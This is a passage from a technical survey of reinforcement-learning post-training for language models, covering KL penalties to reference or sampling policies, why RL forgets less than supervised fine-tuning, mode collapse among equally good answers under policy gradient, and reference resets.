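Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio within one batch. Some recipes set a looser limit on increases than on decreases so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise faster.

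Mismatch control addresses differences between the two programs that large training systems usually use, a fast one to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, which makes the data slightly off-policy and can ruin a run. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, reports that performance dropped drastically after a few RL steps when a routine for choosing which earlier tokens to attend to gave inconsistent results from one call to the next. Its training recipe ignores a token if its probability under one program is more than twice its probability under the other.

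*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a filter that drops a whole response if its reward is below average and the current policy is much less likely to generate it than when it was sampled. The filter compares the current policy's probabilities with those from the software that generated the response, so it detects both differences between the sampling and training software and changes in the weights since sampling.

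Recipes that use a "KL penalty" don't all measure it from the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.04 to its GRPO baseline, but measures it from the policy that generated the rollouts. The models in those experiments started from random weights, so there was no earlier model to stay close to. The penalty instead kept the policy close to the one that generated the data used to compute its advantages. Without it, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of the rollout.

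### From standard practice to an optional extra

Penalizing KL divergence from a fixed reference became standard with RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the outputs. The reward model only approximates those preferences, so a policy that moves far enough from the reference can produce outputs that score well but read badly. Lambert's *Lecture 10* traces the penalty back to 2017 work on dialogue agents. The first RLHF paper on language models, in 2019, set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β by up to 2% at a time, so that runs with different random seeds would end up at similar distances from the reference. Developers later moved to a small constant β.

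The case for a KL penalty is weaker for reasoning models, because they can be trained with automatic checks of mathematical answers, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, has no KL term in its objective. DeepSeek-R1, released the same year, kept one with β = 0.001. Several groups argued that the penalty should be removed because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to diverge from its base.

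NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) replies that this argument often applies to purely pretrained models. The researchers started instead from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other developers had already fine-tuned on reasoning, and a penalty with β = 0.0001 helped keep training stable and outputs varied. Over a long run, though, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and updates shrank, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. Each reset sets the measured KL back to zero, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the base. A later section covers the theory of resets.

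A stronger KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent a decline in performance. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its score on a set of competition problems peaked, then continued training with penalties of different strengths on distance from that checkpoint. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the score still fell, but later. With β at 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Penalising distance from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

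Their measurements suggest why. Raising β cut the reverse KL sharply but reduced the forward KL much less, so the policy kept to responses that had reasonable probability under the reference but lost many of the reference's other ways of solving problems. Adding one correct response from the reference to each group of rollouts stabilised training where the penalty had failed. The experiment tracked the decline on a single benchmark, but we would expect this asymmetry because reverse KL penalises a policy only slightly for dropping a response.

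Technical reports on leading open models show several different choices:

- *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, keeps a penalty to a reference policy but varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, its developers found that a weak penalty or none could give better results. They also corrected the K3 estimator, whose gradient can become extremely large when a sampled token is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference.
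- *GLM-5*, from February 2026, drops the KL term from its reasoning RL "to accelerate RL improvement". A final stage then trains the model to match earlier checkpoints on its own outputs, to recover skills that later stages had eroded.
- *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the same month, penalises the squared difference between a token's log-probability under the new policy and under the one that generated the batch. This resembles a KL penalty, but there is no fixed reference.
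- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists with GRPO at settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, and doesn't give a KL weight. To combine them, it trains a single model to minimise its reverse KL from more than ten specialists. Reverse KL is central to this last stage, but it pulls the model towards other RL-trained models and not towards the base.

Lambert sees a general shift in 2026 from penalizing drift from a reference model to controlling drift from the sampling policy, especially for models that use tools over many turns. When Lambert's group trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. Instability grew in episodes of more than ten turns and was absent in those of fewer than five, which fits the view that errors from sampling mismatch build up over long rollouts.

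Without the penalty, the policy doesn't necessarily drift without limit. In a run that Lambert presents as healthy, a seven-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained was then trained for about a million episodes with β = 0. Its KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated around a roughly steady level, while its reward kept climbing. This is only one run, but something other than a penalty must have caused the KL to level off.

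A paper's training objective may include a KL penalty that the developers didn't use. *DeepTool* (2026), for example, shows a KL term in its objective but lists the term's coefficient as 0.0 in the settings.

OpenAI described the KL penalty in its early RLHF work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the full RL objectives of their current closed models, the value of any β, or the measured KL between the models before and after RL. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a penalty keeps any of these models near its base.

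## Why does RL forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In most comparisons, RL causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even without a KL penalty. The leading explanation is that on-policy sampling keeps the trained model close to the base model, though work from 2026 suggests that poorly chosen SFT settings account for much of the difference.

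### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The language models' RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with worked answers from stronger models for mathematics and chemistry.

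To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

A run that learns less usually forgets less too, so comparing one RL run with one SFT run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely moved with RL but fell with SFT. The drop under SFT was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT.

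### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. This required hundreds of runs, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 6. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. RL rewarded any correct label, while SFT taught an arbitrarily chosen one, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.

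The best predictor was the forward KL between the base and the trained model, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in this KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), and the RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. Other candidates did worse:

| Change between base and trained model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
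| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of weight changes (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of activation changes (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

They also rejected the sparsity of weight updates as an explanation, since it depended on numerical precision in their runs (a later section covers this). Reverse KL did nearly as well as forward KL, so the experiment only slightly supports preferring forward KL.

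In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL from the starting model grew, although larger models lost less.

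Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic explanation for why a change in answers about chemistry should predict a loss of skill at coding. The two tasks share weights, and in the digit experiment, training steps that changed the digit outputs more also tended to move the weights further in the direction that raised the error on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested the law on the largest models.

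### Testing the KL explanation

If KL determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels require the smallest possible change. For the digits, such labels are easy to compute by rescaling the base model's probabilities for the correct labels, as in the previous section. If the base model divides its probability equally among the five even digits when it sees a 6, the KL-minimal labels require no change. Labelling every even digit 0 is just as correct, but a model that gives that label 99% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other four even digits has a forward KL of 3.2 nats.

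SFT on the KL-minimal labels kept more of the old skill than RL did and gave the best trade-off of any method. SFT on labels from an RL-trained model matched RL. So in this setting, forgetting depended on which outputs the model learned to produce, and RL itself gave no further advantage. This test covers only the digit classifier, because language models have too many possible responses to calculate the KL-minimal labels.

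The other test used the chemistry task. RL differs from SFT in training on the model's own samples, and also in pushing down the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by comparing four methods:

| Source of the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Learns from correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
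| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce weights correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0, which amounts to rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. It behaved much like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small KL, while SimPO behaved like SFT. This suggests that RL forgets less because it uses on-policy data, not because it learns from mistakes. Demonstrations, unlike the model's own samples, can pull the model towards a distant distribution. The next section covers Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient converges to the perfect policy nearest to its starting point.

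### Does RL protect skills by skipping some prompts?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on seven tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best level with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly, to 48.3%. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, but it made later training so unstable that some runs needed several restarts.

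Shenfeld and colleagues read Lai's explanation as saying that RL benefits from learning from its failures, and their four-way comparison is evidence against that. A June 2026 revision of Lai's paper gives a different explanation. GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward, so it doesn't update the model on prompts that the model has mastered or can't yet do, while SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer in both cases.

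Two results make this hard to accept as the main cause. 1–0 Reinforce keeps reinforcing correct answers to prompts the model has mastered, yet it retained old skills about as well as GRPO. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts on which the model had no success before training, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If their account were right, removing prompts that carry no signal should have changed little, although some of those prompts might have become solvable later in training. Their claim that RL doesn't train a model towards answers it can't yet produce is more defensible, and it follows from on-policy sampling.

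### Modes and the direction of KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with between one and eight billion parameters. Their SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, in percentage points, where a negative drop means that the other skills improved:

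| Task used for training | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO without its KL penalty gave a similar trade-off except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't compare rollouts within a group, learned less than GRPO but generally forgot little.

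Chen and colleagues explain the difference in terms of modes, or clusters of likely outputs. SFT minimises KL(target || trained), and RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(trained || target). The target here is the policy that training aims for, not the base model, so these divergences are different from the forward and reverse KL in the forgetting law. RL is usually expected to forget *more*, because KL(trained || target) rises only slightly when the trained policy drops one of the target's modes.

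Chen and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to show when that expectation fails. If the model is a single curve over the old behaviour, it has to move away from the old behaviour to reach the new one. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new behaviour, the SFT-like objective had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and the RL-like objective had lost 0.70. They then gave the model two curves, one over the old behaviour and another part of the way to the new. The RL-like objective moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged. The SFT-like objective took probability from the first curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old behaviour. When the new behaviour was further away, the RL-like objective began to forget as well.

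Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse this two-curve model mathematically. Let β be the share of probability that the model gives to the old behaviour. If the SFT data contain only the new behaviour, and the two don't overlap, the loss includes the term

ln [1 / (1 − β)]

This is 1.39 nats when β is 0.75 and falls to zero only when β is zero. SFT therefore keeps shrinking the old behaviour until it disappears, even if the model represents it perfectly. For RL, they assume a target that gives the old behaviour a share α. The corresponding term is

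β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

which is zero at β = α, so the old behaviour keeps its share. If the behaviours overlap a little, RL also disturbs the shape of the old one, but this effect shrinks exponentially as they move apart.

Much of the difference in this comparison arises because the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data don't. If a fraction λ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the best β becomes λ and SFT retains it too. When RL rewards only the new task and has no KL penalty, its target doesn't protect the old behaviour, yet Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting in that case. The analysis also leaves out prompts. In a real language model, raising the probability of good answers to chemistry prompts doesn't have to lower the probability of good answers to coding prompts. The analysis shows how the direction of KL can matter, but it doesn't explain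 retention in RL runs without a KL penalty.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple linear classifier to describe another way SFT can cause forgetting. Demonstrations teach the correct answer along with incidental preferences among correct answers. Fitting those preferences can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even when every label is correct. RL rewards all correct answers equally, so with exact gradients and a symmetric starting point it doesn't learn the preferences. The digit experiment has the same structure, since labelling every even digit as 0 teaches a preference that the task doesn't require.

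### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Chen and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning with responses sampled once, from the starting model, and found that it caused heavy forgetting. The one-billion-parameter Llama, trained this way on general knowledge, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO.

This is surprising given the digit result, because keeping only a model's correct responses gives, on average, the KL-minimal labels with which SFT beat RL. The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues drew only five responses per prompt, and training repeatedly on so few examples makes a model favour those particular responses. Consistent with this, the measured forward KL was 39.3 for rejection fine-tuning and 4.1 for GRPO. Sampling new responses at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the prompts) removed most of the forgetting, so developers may not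 need fresh samples at every step.

The same measurements weaken the case for the forgetting law. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, rejection fine-tuning gave a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on another model's answers gave a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles gave the small Llama a KL of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks. These KL estimates come from only 100 examples each, and response length may explain some of the differences between tasks. Still, they suggest that KL distinguishes RL from SFT better than it ranks kinds of SFT, and that a single curve won't fit every task.

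Nie argues that the source of the training contexts matters more for forgetting than distance from the base model. SFT corrects the model in contexts from someone else's text, while RL corrects it in contexts the model generated itself. Nie tested this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, using school mathematics as the new task and two question-answering benchmarks to measure retention.

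A deliberately harsh SFT run reduced the average retention score to 83% of its original level. Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher for a fresh student. The student wrote the beginnings of answers, the teacher continued them, and the student trained on the continuations. The student kept 95% of its original retention score and beat its teacher on all three benchmarks. Yet by Nie's measure of drift, the teacher's and student's outputs had moved almost equally far from the base model's.

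That measure compares features of the words used, so it could miss changes in meaning, and the study covers one small model. Training on text from another source evidently doesn't have to cause forgetting, because a mild SFT run in Nie's results improved mathematics accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with no average loss on the other benchmarks. The RL run reached 47.2%.

### How much of the difference comes from tuning?

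Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier studies made SFT look worse by choosing settings based only on the new task. They revisited the worst SFT result in *Retaining by Doing*, which came from training an 8B Llama model on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a gentler SFT run scored 1 point lower on the new task than the most aggressive run, but 9 points higher on old tasks.

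Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but SFT then failed to learn the new task well enough. Batch size may explain the disagreement, because a lower learning rate requires more steps, and smaller batches provide more steps from the same data.

Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see a demonstration. It tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT, but it could also cause a lot of forgetting when they chose settings only by the score on the new task. On-policy data therefore seems to make retention easier without being necessary or sufficient for it. This is compatible with the KL law, because a gentle SFT run may also stay closer to the base model.

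This criticism applies more to some of the older comparisons than to others. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for GRPO. Their SFT model also learned more on some tasks, scoring 62.2% on questions about pathology images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a fairer test by trying several learning rates for both methods, starting from the same minimum, though a still lower rate might have helped SFT more.

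RL can also forget a good deal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests relied on old datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images and text, on five tasks released in 2025, one after another:

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
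|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

SFT still lost the most, at 22 points, but GRPO without a penalty lost 11 and GSPO lost 14. The KL penalty helped in this model, but not consistently across the three sizes they tested.

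Luo and colleagues blame the prompts on which developers measure KL. A penalty on new-task prompts limits changes on old tasks only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. They prove that the average reward on an old task can't change by more than

(range of rewards) × √(*H* × KL per token / 2)

where *H* is the maximum response length and the KL is from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the old policy's responses to old prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a thousand tokens and 0.0001 nats per token, the loss is at most 0.22. The forgetting law has no such guarantee, because it uses new prompts, and it may work best when old and new tasks depend on much the same parts of the network. CPO instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks.

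### A study of attention heads

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the cause inside the network. They used the same model and chemistry task as Shenfeld and colleagues, but ran SFT first and then trained the resulting model with RL, without a KL penalty.

They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For each model, they replaced the activity of some heads with their activity on an altered question, such as one with a different molecule. They then searched for a limited set of heads, which they call a circuit, that could switch the answer to the one for the altered question. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 and included 52% of the heads in the original circuit. The RL model's had about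 296 and included 68%.

The circuits are so large that a random set of heads as big as the SFT circuit would include about 46% of the original circuit, and one as big as the RL circuit would include about 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap with the original is therefore only slightly above chance, while the RL circuit's is clearly above it. Both circuits come from chemistry questions, so the overlap doesn't directly show that the heads used for coding or common sense survived.

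Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model retained old skills better despite a *larger* output KL from the original model. This seems to contradict the forgetting law, but they define KL over the retention benchmarks, whereas the law concerns KL on the new task. Their RL model also kept any changes SFT had made, so the study doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point. They report no KL values, so the size of the discrepancy can't be judged.

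If the finding holds up, it challenges another assumption, that a model keeps an old skill only while its outputs on old prompts stay close to the original ones. Luo's bound doesn't imply this. It guarantees little loss of skill when the KL on old prompts is small, but a model with a large KL may lose none, because it can word its answers differently and still get them right.

### Can a model keep its old skills and gain a new mechanism?

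The eight-billion-parameter Llama gained 60 points on arithmetic puzzles with no loss elsewhere. It may have learned a new procedure or begun to use an old one more reliably. We can't tell which from its scores on other tasks, because a model that learned a new procedure and used it only on puzzles would also do as well as before on tests of general knowledge.

Comparisons of internal activity have the same limitation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their trained models and the base model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means that a trained model arranges the paragraphs as the base model does. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. But Wikipedia text might never activate a procedure that RL had built for one kind of problem.

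The bell-curve simulation suggests that a model can learn new behaviour while retaining the old. In it, RL preserves the old behaviour because the model has a second component that can move, and that component moves all the way to the new target. Nothing in the simulation limits the second component to behaviour the model already had.

Low forgetting is better evidence that RL didn't replace an existing learning procedure than that it didn't add a new one. If RL had overwritten a general learning procedure, we would expect scores to fall on many benchmarks. A new learned learner that worked alongside the old ones and was active only on certain inputs would leave those scores intact. Heavy forgetting wouldn't show that a new mechanism had formed, either. SFT lowered the same Llama model's scores on other tasks by 38.5 points while improving its general knowledge by 11 points, and gentler SFT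 later achieved a larger gain with almost no loss.

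## Does policy gradient settle on the nearest good policy?

Policy gradient settles on the nearest good policy only under idealised conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to the perfect policy closest to its starting point, which would help explain why RL forgets so little. But their proof replaces each small gradient step with a much larger, exact one. Real gradient steps favour whichever good answer was already most common, and the policy can lose other good answers during training.

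### The theorem

The proof starts from a lemma about filtering. If we sample from a policy π and discard every failure, the remaining responses follow π conditioned on success. As with the price of making an event certain, this is the smallest possible reverse-KL move to a policy that always succeeds. To see why, take any such policy *q*:

KL(*q* || π) = ln(1 / success rate of π) + KL(*q* || π conditioned on success)

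The success rate of π doesn't depend on *q*, and the remaining KL is zero only when *q* matches the conditioned policy.

Take the earlier example of three actions, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and rewards 0, 1 and 1. Here are four perfect policies:

| Perfect policy (A, B, C) | Reverse KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.30 nats |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.53 nats |
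| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.53 nats |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3.91 nats |

The nearest one keeps the original 4:1 split between B and C, but abandoning C altogether costs only 0.22 nats more.

By the theorem, policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent. The proof treats training as a loop that filters the current policy's outputs and then refits the policy to what is left by minimising KL(filtered || new policy). It assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, such as a softmax over fixed features, and include a perfect policy. It also assumes that every refit is exact, or at least that the errors have a finite sum.

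### What gradient steps do instead

Shenfeld and colleagues show that the policy gradient points in the direction that improves the fit to the filtered outputs. Ordinary training takes only one small step in that direction before sampling again, so it doesn't perform the exact refit. In the example, an exact refit would go straight to (0, 0.8, 0.2), whereas gradient steps widen the split from the start.

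Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rate of change for exact gradients and very small steps. With *a* for an action's advantage, it is

d/d*t* ln(π_B / π_C) = π_B *a*_B − π_C *a*_C

B and C have the same reward and therefore the same advantage, so the ratio of B's probability to C's grows as long as B is more likely and the policy still fails sometimes. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this holds for any two equally good options that start with unequal probabilities, and Geodesic gives a simpler proof.

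We can calculate the whole path for this example, because the sum of the logits stays constant during training and so does exp(−θ_C) − exp(−θ_B):

| Success rate | Policy (A, B, C) | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900, 0.080, 0.020 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.500, 0.454, 0.046 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.100, 0.868, 0.032 | 27 |
| 99% | 0.010, 0.979, 0.011 | 88 |
| 99.9% | 0.001, 0.995, 0.004 | 276 |

C gains probability at first, as both good actions take it from A, but C ends up less likely than it was before training. The policy converges to (0, 1, 0) rather than the theorem's (0, 0.8, 0.2). With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not the path.

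The theorem's allowance for small errors doesn't help, because the refit errors have an infinite sum. Late in training, the error at each step is roughly equal to the failure rate, which falls in proportion to 1/*t*. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that real training may miss the nearest policy because neural networks aren't exponential families. The three-action softmax also misses it, even though it is an exponential family.

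Natural-gradient steps would keep the 4:1 split. A natural-gradient method measures the size of a step by how much the policy's distribution changes, rather than by how far the logits move, as an ordinary gradient method does. Measuring steps this way cancels the factor of πᵢ in the gradient formula, so each logit moves in proportion to its advantage alone. The logits of B and C then rise by the same amount, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 4. Rejection fine-tuning would also roughly preserve the split if developers drew many samples and trained until the model fitted them, because this approximates the exact refit in the proof.

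### Collapse among equally good answers

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that every policy that is always correct gets the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among the correct answers. The reward therefore doesn't correct an uneven division, and the result depends on the starting point and on chance. In their small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO started from equal probabilities but still collapsed onto one output, because that output happened to be sampled more often early on and the updates amplified its lead. Geodesic found the same effect in simulations, where larger batches and a lower learning rate weakened it.

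A rare answer can still turn up after its probability falls far below one divided by the group size, so Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate the loss when they call it irreversible at that point. In the example, C appears in 15% of groups of eight at the start and in 9% when the success rate reaches 99%. By then, 92% of groups contain only correct answers and give no signal, so training has mostly stopped widening the split and does nothing to repair it.

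When answers are equally good, the advantage shrinks as the policy improves. Sinha and colleagues overlook this when they argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, with the ratio growing exponentially. In the three-action example, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time, so a run that stops early may keep much of its variety. But Sinha and colleagues did observe a severe collapse in their experiment, where GRPO put most of its probability on one of four equally good regions of a two-dimensional grid, despite a bonus for randomness.

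Language models share weights across responses instead of having a separate logit for each one, so these formulas don't apply to them directly. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested whether language models collapse anyway, using problems with several valid solutions where a program can tell which one a response contains. In a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, the model became more accurate during training while its correct outputs concentrated on one answer. GRPO and a close variant substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions in open-weight models of three sizes.

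*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes measuring this loss with the exponential of the entropy among correct solutions, which gives an effective number of solutions. In the three-action example, this number falls from 1.65 at the start to 1.06 at a 99% success rate. The paper defines collapse as the concentration of probability, not the removal of solutions.

Some proposed remedies are designed to produce an even split. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. On the two-dimensional grid, this recovered all four regions. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven splits among correct answers. In the three-action example, the target of both methods is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is exactly as far from the starting policy in reverse KL as complete collapse onto B. A method can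 therefore keep a variety of answers without staying near the base.

A policy can also lose behaviour on inputs that training never uses. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the rest. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then ran RL only on questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although both labels had the same questions. They deliberately linked the labels to the characters, so the result shows that such losses can happen but not how common they are.

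### Losing the best answer while the reward rises

Collapse among equally good answers doesn't lower the success rate, but Huang and colleagues show that the same process can nearly eliminate the best answer in favour of a slightly worse one. They call this coverage collapse. Their example has a single prompt, and ε is how close to the maximum reward we want training to get. The best response has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/6. A runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a base probability of 1/3, and at least 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half.

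On this example, REINFORCE with exact gradients begins by moving probability from the worthless responses to the two good ones. The second-best response starts out twice as likely as the best one, so it gains probability faster and its lead grows. The expected reward rises at every step of this phase, yet the best response's probability falls to around exp(−1/(4√ε)). With ε = 0.0001, it drops from one in six to less than one in ten billion. Even at the highest learning rate the theorem covers, REINFORCE then needs more than 50 billion steps to get within ε of the maximum and stay there. Sampling from the base model would find the best response after six attempts on average.

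This is a worst case, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is almost uninformative. With ε = 0.0001, a policy stuck on the runner-up falls short of the maximum reward by only 0.0003, so a developer watching the reward curve would have little reason to suspect that the policy had lost a behaviour.

A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the policy to finish within ε of the maximum, the penalty's coefficient β can be at most about 2.2ε. The penalty in effect gives each response that has become rarer a bonus of β ln(base probability / current probability). With ε = 0.0001, a response that has become a million times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.003, and the gradient then multiplies this by the response's tiny probability. The penalty eventually pulls the policy back, but it has little effect until most of the collapse has happened.

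### How resets let small moves travel far

Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty whose reference developers regularly replace with the current policy. Each round of training then has a target close to the current policy, which it can reach without losing coverage. If training reaches every target exactly, the policy after *t* rounds is

base(*y*) exp(*t* r(*y*)/β) / Z

Equally rewarded responses keep their relative frequencies, as they would under natural-gradient steps, and the best responses never become rarer. If training reaches each target only to within a set tolerance, then on most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the base model to produce a best response throughout training.

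On a similar problem with a larger gap between the rewards of the good responses (1 and 0.8), training with a weak penalty for moving away from a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99. With a strong penalty, it took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10.

Resetting the reference after every step would make the KL penalty ineffective. The penalty's gradient is zero when the policy equals its reference, so every step would be an ordinary unpenalised one. Huang and colleagues note that common recipes use only one to four steps on each batch, whereas their theory requires solving each round fairly accurately.

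Their full guarantees apply to models in which only a linear layer over fixed features is trained, and they treat a whole response as a single choice. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the base model's coverage coefficient, so even with resets, finding a response that the base model almost never produces takes many samples.

Resets can still move a policy far from where it started. The one-in-a-million behaviour from earlier earns a reward 1 higher than anything else. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the best policy shows the behaviour fewer than three times in a million. With resets, and enough sampling to reach each round's target, every round multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 2.7. The behaviour becomes more likely than not after 14 rounds and reaches 99.8% after 20.

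In this example, no round moves the policy more than an eighth of a nat from its latest reference. The 20 moves add up to about half a nat, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the base. KL divergences don't add up along a path as distances do, so many small ones can lead to a large one. So capping the KL of each update, like clipping, doesn't limit how far a long run can move the policy. Developers have to compare the trained model with the original base to measure how far it has moved.

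## Are RL weight updates sparse, and would it matter?

A model saved after RL often shares most of its weights with the model that training started from, mostly because of rounding. RL changes nearly every weight slightly, but the number format developers usually use is too coarse to record most of these changes. As a result, the saved model seems to stay near the base in its weights as well as its outputs.

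### Counting unchanged weights

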